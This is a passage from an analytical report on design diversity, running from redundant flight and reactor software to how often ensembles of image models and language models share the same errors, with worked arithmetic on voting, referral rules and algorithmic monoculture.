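Aircraft makers adopted software diversity despite the dispute. On the Airbus A310, two different programs on different processors control the slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnects and the crew lands using backup procedures. Later Airbus flight controls use pairs of different computers in which one monitors the other. If their outputs differ too much, the pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of software, takes over. Boeing, by contrast, relied on a single, very carefully developed program for the flight controls of its 777.

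Nuclear plants can use a simpler rule than voting because a reactor has a safe state and a false alarm only means losing some electricity output. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, describe parallel channels that each read plant data and can shut down the reactor alone. CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, have two different computer systems connected to separate shutdown mechanisms. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid, so the systems differ physically as well as in their software.

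A team that wants separate channels also has to look for what the channels share. Common-cause failure analysis is the search for any single event or mistake that could disable several components at once. Analysts check whether the components share a power supply, a cooling system or a room that could flood, whether one maintenance crew could set them all wrongly, and whether one specification could mislead all the designers. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triple system.

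Engineers often summarise the answers in a number, β, the share of one component's failures that also disable its partners. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 demands and β is 5 per cent. Both then fail together about once in 20,000 demands (0.05 × 0.001), compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. A third pump with the same weaknesses would hardly change that figure, so the money would be better spent on a separate power supply. Buyers of vehicle models could ask similar questions about image feeds, labelling instructions, base models and software updates.

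Testing alone cannot show that a critical system has avoided common causes of failure. US aviation rules allow no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. If the programs in a system failed independently, engineers could test each one for a much shorter time and multiply the failure rates. But Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates, because counting joint failures would take as long as testing the whole system.

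### Kinds of difference between learned models

Learned models can differ in more ways than programs written from one specification can. The table ranks six kinds of difference from weakest to strongest, where a stronger difference leaves the models with fewer shared sources of error.

| What differs | What the models still share |
|---|---|
| Random start | Data, labels, architecture and training method |
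| Architecture | Data, labels and often the training method |
| Training method | Often the data, and the task's definition |
| Training data | The kind of input, and often the labelling rules |
| Kind of sensor | The scene, and often the labelling rules |
| Learned or rule-based method | The input, if both read the same sensor |

This ranking is approximate because no experiment has compared all six kinds under the same conditions. *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) found that existing knowledge did not support any strong general recommendation for conventional software. Two models with different architectures but the same training images may well make more similar errors than two with the same architecture but different training images.

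The standard way to make models fail differently is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017. Developers train the same network several times, often five, with different random starting parameters and the images in a different order, then average the probabilities. If five vehicle models give a lorry chances of 99, 97, 90, 60 and 35 per cent of being military, the ensemble reports 76 per cent. An officer who saw only the first model's result would not have known there was any doubt. But if all five models have learned to treat bare earth as a sign of a military vehicle, they will all give a high probability for a lorry parked on bare earth, and so will the ensemble.

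Deep ensembles have a good record under distribution shift. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared several ways of estimating confidence on increasingly corrupted inputs. Every method's confidence became less reliable with more corruption, but deep ensembles usually remained the most reliable, and about five networks gave most of the benefit. In 2022, Abe and colleagues showed that a single larger network could match an ensemble on both familiar and shifted images. They also found that disagreement between the members added little to the ensemble's ability to detect unfamiliar images. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from better overall accuracy, which a buyer could also get from one larger model.

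The ResNet-50 models in the underspecification experiment differed only in their random seed, and they often gave the same wrong answer on unfamiliar images. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) therefore goes too far in describing deep ensembles as combining models that make independent errors.

**Architecture.** Nagao and Machida measured how much combining different architectures helps object detection in a driving simulator (*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, October 2026). With one model, about 19 per cent of detections were errors, counting both missed objects and false detections. With five architectures given the same image, all five made an error on about 4 per cent of detections. Two models from the YOLO family shared errors on about 15 per cent of detections, compared with 7 per cent for the best pair of different architectures.

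They also ran one model on images from five cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres either side of the centre. The share of errors common to all five views fell to about 10 per cent. *Data Diversity* similarly proposes running a program on several equivalent forms of the same input, because faults often appear only in special cases. Varying the camera view needs no second model, but it helped less than changing the architecture did.

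*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of varying the model, the programming language and the style of prompt. Twelve language models solved 224 programming problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers then measured the gain from a majority vote among three programs as a share of the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

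| What the three programs had in common | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Same model | 27% |
| Same programming language | 37% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% |
| Different models | 44% |

Changing the model did the most to make the programs fail differently, and rewording the prompt did almost nothing. A change of model usually changes the architecture, training method and data together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Programs can also fail in different patterns for the same reason. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 failure patterns, but most failed because they used the same rule of thumb, which ignored how values were arranged on a grid.

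**Training method.** In 2021, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk compared many image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard test. Some had learned from labelled pictures, while others had learned to match pictures with captions. The more the training methods differed, the less similar the models' errors were. Two models that were each right about 76.5 per cent of the time were right 83.4 per cent of the time when combined. The pairs whose methods differed most also had different training data, so some of the gain may have come from the data.

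Training models on different data can keep them from all learning the same shortcut, such as relying on surgical ink in skin-cancer pictures. A model trained on pictures from hospitals where doctors do not draw on the skin would not learn to use ink. But the collections have to differ in the feature that creates the shortcut. Two suppliers could photograph tanks on different training grounds and still both show most of the tanks on bare earth.

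**Kind of sensor.** A heat camera can show a warm engine under a painted sheet that fools an ordinary camera. Snow or dust may still affect both, and an opponent can heat a decoy. The physical difference between sensors matters more than their number. Nagao and Machida's five cameras all recorded visible light, so darkness would have affected them all. US missile warning applies the same principle by requiring two physically different sensors.

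**Learned and rule-based methods.** A rule that engineers write from physics isn't trained on data, so it can't learn a shortcut from it. If a vehicle model labels something a tank while radar shows it moving at 150 kilometres an hour, a speed limit can reject the label. The rule can't replace the model, because it only catches errors that break a known physical limit and can't tell a slow tank from a slow lorry.

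In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) combined several perception models for a simulated car and periodically restored them to a clean state. This improved correctness despite cyberattacks and faults that did not come from training. Restoring a model can repair damage to its stored parameters, but it will not remove a shortcut the model learned in training, because the clean copy has the same shortcut.

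### Training models to disagree

Developers usually leave it to chance whether two models learn different shortcuts. Two methods from 2022, DivDis and D-BAT, train models to rely on different rules. Suppose all the tanks in the labelled images are on bare earth and all the cars are on tarmac. The air force also has unlabelled images from the area where it will use the models, and in these some tanks are on roads and some pickups are on sand.

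D-BAT trains a first model in the ordinary way, and it may learn to judge by the ground. A second model then has two goals. It must give the right labels on the labelled images and disagree with the first model on the unlabelled ones. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for "military" on an unlabelled image, training adds the penalty

−log[p₁ × (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁) × p₂]

The penalty is 2.35 if both models give a probability of 95 per cent, and 0.10 if one gives 95 per cent and the other 5 per cent. If the second model used the ground to classify images, it would agree with the first and the penalty would stay high. Using the vehicle's shape meets both goals, because the second model then classifies the labelled images correctly and disagrees with the first about tanks on roads and pickups on sand.

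DivDis trains several output layers together on top of one network and penalises statistical dependence between their predictions on the unlabelled images. A person then labels a few images on which the layers disagree, and the developers keep the layer that does best. The extra layers help the developers find one good rule, so the air force need not run them all in the field.

Both methods depend on the unlabelled images. If every tank in those images also stands on bare earth, judging by ground and judging by shape give the same answers, and the second model can disagree with the first only by making mistakes. The second model might also find another shortcut, such as the size of the vehicle, so someone still has to check which rule is right.

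### Twenty-eight forecasts of one epidemic

Using different methods may do little to make models fail differently when the data are the same, as forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic in the United States show. Between April 2020 and November 2021, a forecasting project run with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined 28 models. Some simulated how the disease spreads, some extended statistical trends, and others were neural networks. Most relied on the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

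In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) compared the models' errors with those of a simple baseline, which predicts that the latest figure will stay the same. The median model's error was 13 per cent smaller than the baseline's, the best model's was 33 per cent smaller, and the combined forecast's was 34 per cent smaller.

They calculated that 28 independent and unbiased models would together have beaten the baseline by 97 per cent, even if each model alone beat it by only 5 per cent. The 97 per cent figure is too high because they divided each model's typical error by 28. Averaging 28 independent forecasts divides the variance by 28, so it divides the typical error by the square root of 28, about 5.3. The combined error would then be 0.95/5.3 = 0.18 of the baseline's, an improvement of 82 per cent, which is still far more than 34 per cent.

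Correlation accounts for much of the gap. In a subset of the models, the average correlation between errors was about 0.60. With 28 models, the earlier formula for averaging correlated models gives 28 / (1 + 27 × 0.60), or only about 1.63 effective votes. If each model had the median model's error, 0.87 of the baseline's, their average would have an error of about 0.87/√1.63 = 0.68, which is 32 per cent better than the baseline and close to the 34 per cent observed. The match may be partly luck, because the correlation came from forecasts of cases over a longer period and the formula ignores any bias the models shared.

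When Dudley and Eisenberg sorted the models into four clusters, the average correlation within a cluster was 0.91, so the 28 teams had effectively produced only a few different forecasts. Dudley and Eisenberg suggest that competitions encourage this similarity by ranking each model on its own accuracy, so that a team does better by refining a successful approach than by adding new information. They recommend giving more weight to models whose errors differ from the group's, as long as those models still beat the simple baseline.

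Even so, the combined forecast beat the median model by a wide margin and roughly matched the best one, which nobody could have identified beforehand. Averaging therefore gives some protection to a buyer who cannot pick the best model in advance, but the buyer should not expect it to do much better than that model.

### How much accuracy is difference worth?

A less accurate model can improve a group if its errors are different enough. Suppose an officer averages two unbiased counts of the people in a building. If the first model's typical error is 1, the second's is s and their errors have correlation r, the variance of the average is

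(1 + s² + 2rs)/4

The average is better than the first model alone when this is below 1. The table gives the largest error the second model can have.

| Correlation | Second model's error can be up to |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 times the first's |
| 0.6 | 1.23 times |
| 0.9 | 1.05 times |

If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the second model has to be almost as accurate as the first to help, but if the errors are uncorrelated, it can be much less accurate. An officer who knows the error rates can also give the weaker model less weight, which allows even less accurate models to help. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that even much less accurate models could improve a strong one.

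Abe and colleagues reported in 2023 that training already accurate models to differ often makes them perform worse. Adding a reward for disagreement helped ensembles of small, weak networks but harmed ensembles of large ones, while rewarding agreement did the large ones little harm. If two vehicle models are each right on 95 per cent of images, they can disagree on at most 10 per cent. Any more disagreement would require turning correct answers into wrong ones. D-BAT reduces this risk by encouraging disagreement only on unlabelled images, where the models may all be wrong in the same way.

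Nagao and Machida's results show that the least similar pair is not always the best choice. The two detectors with the fewest shared errors were FCOS and SSD. FCOS alone had an average precision of 57.0 out of 100, and SSD had 42.7. Keeping every object that either detector reported gave 55.1, and keeping only those both reported gave 44.5. At least one detector was right more often in this pair than in any other, but neither rule had a way to pick the correct detector when the two disagreed.

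Larger groups did slightly better. A group of four detectors that kept an object if at least two reported it scored 60.9, compared with 58.8 for RetinaNet, the best single model. Adding SSD as a fifth lowered the score to 55.9, because SSD was weak and the rule then required three detectors to agree. The share of errors common to every model fell each time the group grew, so a buyer who looked only at that share would have chosen the group of five.

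In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, no combination beat the strongest model. The best pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, solved 97 per cent of problems when they voted in threes, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98 per cent. Voting did improve on the average of the group's members, but that gain is weak evidence for buying a group. The count excluded programs that had failed three basic tests, and the experiment did not include the largest models of 2026.

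## How similar today's language models are in their errors

Premise 2 of the argument is that models built differently will often fail on different cases. Language models are a good test of this because hundreds of them, from dozens of companies, have answered the same published question sets. Researchers can check how often two models both get a question wrong, and whether they then give the same wrong answer.

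### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

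On Helm questions that two models both got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, the average was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

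Models from the same company matched more often, but accuracy made a bigger difference on Helm, where a shared company added about 2 percentage points. The fitted formula predicts that even two models from different companies will match about 74 per cent of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. A buyer who picks the two most accurate models on the market is therefore likely to get two that make similar mistakes.

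Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and many people would choose them too. The 60 per cent figure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that counts agreement on all questions and corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure compares their agreement with what independent errors would produce:

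similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80 per cent of questions with five options. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 65 per cent of questions: 64 per cent where both are right and 1 per cent where both choose the same wrong option. If they actually agree on 79 per cent, the similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.4. Goel and colleagues computed agreement from the probability each model gave to every option, which also captures cases where the models nearly agreed.

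One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The similarity of their errors rose steadily with accuracy. Because the measure of similarity corrects for accuracy, the rise isn't just due to better models being right more often.

Models are also less reliable at checking the work of models similar to them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without seeing the solutions, and every one gave higher marks to models that resembled it. A large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

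### When the whole group is wrong

Kohli's nine judges counted for only about two independent votes, although they came from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

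Kohli then simulated judges that made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates, but independently. A majority of the simulated judges was right about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the real majority. All nine real judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them, when the expected rate for independent errors was about 0.02 per cent. Unanimous panels were therefore wrong too often for an officer to treat their verdicts as nearly certain.

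Changing the wording of the instructions or the order of the labels barely changed the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, lowering the number from 2.18 to 1.94. On three other tasks, it ranged from 1.99 to 2.48.

Chen tested newer models and far more of them, 67 from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the mathematics problems. Chen then simulated all 67 together using the hidden-score model of errors described earlier, with the correlation for each pair set to reproduce how often that pair failed together. In the simulation, all 67 failed on only 2.3 per cent of problems. The gap between the observed and simulated rates grows with the size of the group. It is zero for two models because the simulation is fitted to pairs.

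The excess suggests that some problems make every model fail for a common reason, but it is based on only 17 problems. The observed rate is about 2.5 times the rate given by a simpler prediction that uses one correlation for all pairs, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.7 to 3.4. Chen found similar results on a harder mathematics set, where all the models failed on 13 of 298 problems, and in a programming test, where all 18 models failed on 5 of 63.

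### Forecasts, law and estimates

Other studies from 2026 looked for shared errors in work closer to what analysts do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A forecast's error is its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77.

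This figure may overstate how alike the models are, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen and two forecasters know nothing about them. Each answers 50 per cent plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each error and the noise contributes 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29 = 0.86, although the forecasters share only a lack of knowledge. The correlation still matters to a user, because averaging their forecasts would achieve little. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

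Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that lawyers had reviewed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 per cent correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 per cent right. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87 per cent of them chose the same wrong option.

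Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to shared errors. They are mostly right, since 15 models with independent errors and the same average accuracy, about 75 per cent, would have reached about 98 per cent by majority vote. Unequal skill also mattered, because the weakest model scored 57.7 per cent and its vote counted as much as the best model's. A vote among the four strongest models might have come closer to Gemini's score, though those models may also share errors.

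Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied numerical estimates, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. They asked 15 fairly small open models 529 questions that people can answer only roughly, about 350 times each. Averaging 30 answers from one model cut its typical error by a median of only 1.7 per cent. If the answers to each question had been as likely to be too high as too low, the same averaging would have cut the error by 74 to 79 per cent.

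Different models also erred in the same direction. All 15 overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this common trend, the errors of two different models on the same questions still correlated at between 0.60 and 0.69. Letting copies of a model discuss their answers made them agree much more closely but left their shared error as large as before.

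### Why models err alike

The causes are less certain than the similarity. Shared training data is the most obvious possible cause, because all the large developers train on much of the public web. If many websites repeat a mistake about Colombian law, most models will learn it. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) used three standard datasets from fairness research to test the effect of shared data directly, and found that models that shared training data were more likely to fail the same people. These datasets are much simpler than the web, so the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't show how much of the similarity between language models comes from shared data.

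Bommasani and colleagues expected models adapted from the same base model to fail alike, but the results were mixed. Training only a simple final layer on top of the base model made the failures more alike than retraining the whole model did. How similarly two suppliers' products fail may therefore depend on how they adapt the base model they share.

Training methods are also similar. After training a model on web text, developers usually train it further on examples of how to follow instructions, and many also use people's ratings of its answers. Goel and colleagues found that models became more similar as their accuracy rose, and that this trend was steeper among instruction-trained models. A different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to add much variety. Spiro suspects that training on human ratings also pushes models towards similar habits of confidence, but did not test this.

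A third possible cause is distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs. The new model can pick up the older one's mistakes along with its skills. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to limit this effect, but they could not rule it out, because one company can train on another's outputs and text written by models ends up on the web. None of these studies measured how much distillation contributes to shared errors.

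Buying models from different companies helps less than these causes might suggest. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families, and Claude and Gemini were the closest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's effective votes to 1.93. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, models from 20 providers also showed few differences that a buyer could exploit.

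Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether models from different families share fewer errors than models from the same family. They trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of 15 open models to judge whether claims were true. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The rate at which both models accepted the same false claim differed less, at 9.8 per cent within families and 8.9 per cent across them. With another type of classifier, the correlation was again lower across families, but the rate of shared mistakes was slightly higher, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent within families.

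The arithmetic shows why the gain is so small. Suppose two models each accept 25 per cent of false claims. Lowering their error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 13.0 to 11.1 per cent. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but one model improves and accepts 20 per cent of false claims, the share falls almost as far, to 11.2 per cent.

### How much of the similarity is real?

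Part of the measured similarity could come from flaws in the tests. If an answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer counts as making the same mistake. Such questions are most likely to be among those that all models miss. Only five of the Colombian questions were missed by all 15 models. Manrique and colleagues traced one to a document the models had not received, one to ambiguous wording and one to a disputed legal doctrine. In the other two, the correct choice was "both" or "none", which models tend not to choose. So at least three of the five are poor evidence that the models lack the same knowledge.

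Chen's result is open to the same doubt. At a rate of 2.3 per cent, about 8 of the 330 problems would be joint failures, so if 9 of the 17 joint failures came from a faulty key or a grading error, most of the excess would disappear. The evidence for shared errors in general is less vulnerable to this objection. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and flagged 5.5 per cent of the questions, but removing those changed the models' shared error by only about 5 per cent. Kohli's panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80 per cent of the human annotators agreed.

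Multiple-choice questions might also exaggerate similarity, because a model has only a few ways to be wrong. This is a fair criticism of the 60 per cent figure, but the format understates how often all the models fail together. Chen asked the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without the answer options. With the options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models failed on 10 questions, or 12.7 per cent.

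Guessing explains much of the difference. If 50 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would be wrong would be less than one in a million. A test with answer options can therefore make it look as if every question is within at least one model's ability. Real decisions rarely come with a list of options, so the rate measured without options is more relevant to an intelligence analyst. A panel of five language models graded the open answers, and errors shared by the graders could have affected the count. The models may also have given different wrong answers to some of the 10 questions, in which case an analyst could have noticed the disagreement.

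Some questions are harder than others, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that this alone makes separately built programs fail together. Kohli tried to remove the effect by grouping sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them. On the main set, difficulty measured this way explained 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall with three groups and 14 per cent with ten. But Google's *Humanity's First Exam* found that the questions that are hard for people are often different from those that are hard for models, so this method could miss difficulty that only models share. Whether shared errors come from difficulty or another cause matters to a developer looking for a remedy, but much less to an officer, who gets the same wrong advice either way.

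People share errors too, so the models should be compared with a group of people. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the correct answers came from the majority of the same annotators. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the error correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. People seem to be more independent than current models, but a panel of people is also worth far fewer effective votes than it has members.

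### One best model or a group?

If models share most of their errors, a buyer might do better to use only the best one. The table compares the best model with a majority vote. The first four rows come from Kohli's tests of nine models and the last from the test of 15 models on Colombian law.

| Test | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
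| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Smaller groups do no better on average. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models and compared each group's vote with its best member. The vote was more accurate than the best member in 10 per cent of groups on a broad test of knowledge, 5 per cent on questions about common misconceptions, and 0.6 per cent on questions that require combining facts from several documents. On average, the vote's accuracy was 3 to 7 percentage points below the best member's.

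In every one of those groups, another model correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong. Premise 2 therefore holds even for current language models, in the weak form the argument needs. The problem is premise 3, because a simple majority vote loses more correct answers than it gains.

Defenders of groups reply that the researchers picked the best model with hindsight, by scoring all the models and then comparing the group with the top scorer on the same questions. The top score is partly luck. If 15 equally good models were each right 85 per cent of the time, with independent errors, the top score on 305 questions would typically be about 88.5 per cent. Luck of that size cannot explain the whole gap on Colombian law, where Gemini was also significantly better than every other model.

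The best model also changes from task to task. In Kohli's tests, the small open model Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on one set of sentence pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. Chen found that Claude Opus 4.8 did best on a mixture of easier tests, while the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 did best on a harder one. Changing the conditions could matter even more, as it did for the ResNet models that scored almost equally on ordinary images but differently on pixelated ones.

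Using a group of models thus reduces the risk of relying on a poor one. On the Colombian law questions, a buyer who picked one of the 15 models at random would have expected a score of about 75 per cent, and the vote would have added nearly 10 points. A buyer who had tested them all on similar questions would probably have chosen Gemini and lost 6 points by switching to the vote. The case for one model is strongest when the buyer can test on cases like those the model will be used on, but it weakens if conditions may change in ways nobody has tested. A fair trial would choose the best model on one set of cases, then compare it with the group on another set collected under different conditions.

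### Where mixing helped

Mixing models works better when they are about equally good. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74 and 86.5 per cent, and compared a group of three different models with three separate answers from the single best model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated answers from one model.

The mixed group was more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Chen repeated the comparison with 60 different divisions of the data, and the mixed group was more accurate every time, by between 1 and 5 points. On mathematics problems, where the different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance. These results suggest that a buyer who can afford three answers to each question should get them from three comparable models.

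Fortuna and Bertalanič also found a gain from mixing models of similar accuracy. Groups of five different models had 6.6 per cent less error than the average for groups made up of copies of just one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a group of copies of the best model.

Choosing models for their differences can also reduce the risk of a unanimous mistake. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity*, groups chosen for diversity agreed on a wrong answer less often than groups of similar ability. This could help an officer even if the group's vote is no more accurate, because they would see the disagreement.

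### The same person rejected everywhere

Shared errors also matter when many decision-makers each consult one model. If many of them rely on the same or nearly the same model, this is called a monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a monoculture can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the shared model is more accurate than what each decision-maker would otherwise use.

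In their proof, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, the firm that hires second has to take the runner-up from a ranking that may be wrong. If it ranked the remaining candidates itself, it might spot someone the algorithm had underrated. For some levels of accuracy, both firms would on average have hired better people without the algorithm. This loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough.

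Bommasani and colleagues measured how many people every decision-maker fails, and divided that by the number expected if failures were independent. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of applicants. If their errors were independent, all three would refuse 0.1 per cent. If all three actually refuse 2 per cent, the ratio is 20, and those people cannot get a loan from any of the banks, even though each bank's error rate is still 10 per cent. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) reports this pattern in systems already in use, and finds that improving individual models mostly did not remove it.

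Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with language models and real résumés. Twenty firms looking for the same kind of worker each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently and at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have had no interview. If all the firms had used one model, 75 per cent would have had none, because every firm would have picked the same quarter. When each firm used a model drawn at random from a set of 20, about 20 per cent had none, which is far fewer than with one model but far more than with independent choices. Some of that 20 per cent may have been poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject.

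The result changes if each firm has one job to fill. With 30 jobs and 60 applicants, 30 people go without work whichever models the firms use. Kim and colleagues found that a shared model then helped the successful applicants, who tended to receive several offers and could take the job they liked most. Under a shared model, applicants who applied to 30 firms were about twice as likely to find work as those who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. The firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model and best when each used one of the latest models, which were more accurate but also more alike. These findings largely match the theory in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023).

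In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that, because the number of jobs is fixed, critics have exaggerated the harm of exclusion. They add that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find, because investigators have only one ranking to examine. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

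Their argument is weaker for security decisions, which usually have no fixed number of places. A border system flags everyone whose score passes a threshold, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that with fixed thresholds a shared algorithm excludes more people from every opportunity. Suppose innocent travellers each pass five border posts, and each post wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. If all five posts use the same model, 1 traveller in 100 is stopped at every post. If the posts' errors are independent, about 5 in 100 are stopped at least once, and almost nobody is stopped every time. The total number of wrongful stops is the same in both cases. Whether it is worse to stop five people once or one person five times is a moral question, but the person stopped five times has much more reason to complain, and may be unable to travel at all.

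Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a monoculture wastes information, since several different algorithms together can capture more information than one. They answer that everybody could use a single ensemble of the algorithms, which could be at least as accurate as letting each decision-maker choose its own, although they doubt this is practical. At the border posts, a shared ensemble might flag fewer innocent travellers, but all five posts would still stop those it did flag.

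## Rules for combining answers, and the people who read them

An air force with several models could follow a majority vote, act only when all the models agree, act when any one of them gives a warning, or send every disagreement to a person. Each rule produces a different mix of errors, so premise 3 can hold for one decision and fail for another made with the same models.

### Two detectors and one attack

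Suppose an air base has two detectors that watch for incoming attacks. Each misses 5 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of quiet readings, and their errors are independent. If the base acts only when both give an alarm, the false alarm rate falls to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 per cent, but the base misses every attack that either detector misses, and the miss rate rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent. If it acts when either gives an alarm, the miss rate falls to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent, but the false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent.

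Attacks are rare, so suppose there is one in every 100,000 readings. A single detector gives about 1,000 false alarms for each attack, so only about 0.1 per cent of its alarms are genuine. The two detectors both give a false alarm on about 10 of the 100,000 readings, so about 8 per cent of their joint alarms are genuine. This is much better than one detector alone, but most joint alarms are still false.

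The table also includes a majority vote among three such detectors and a referral rule. Under the referral rule, the base acts when both detectors give an alarm, and a person who is right 90 per cent of the time decides when only one does.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed attacks | Alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Both must give an alarm | 0.01% | 9.75% | 8% |
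| Either is enough | 1.99% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Majority of three | 0.03% | 0.73% | 3% |
| Refer disagreements | 0.21% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Referral makes fewer errors of both kinds than one detector does. But the person has to examine about 1,980 disputed readings in every 100,000, and only about one in 21,000 of them comes from a real attack. Someone who has dismissed thousands of false alarms in a row may no longer be right 90 per cent of the time.

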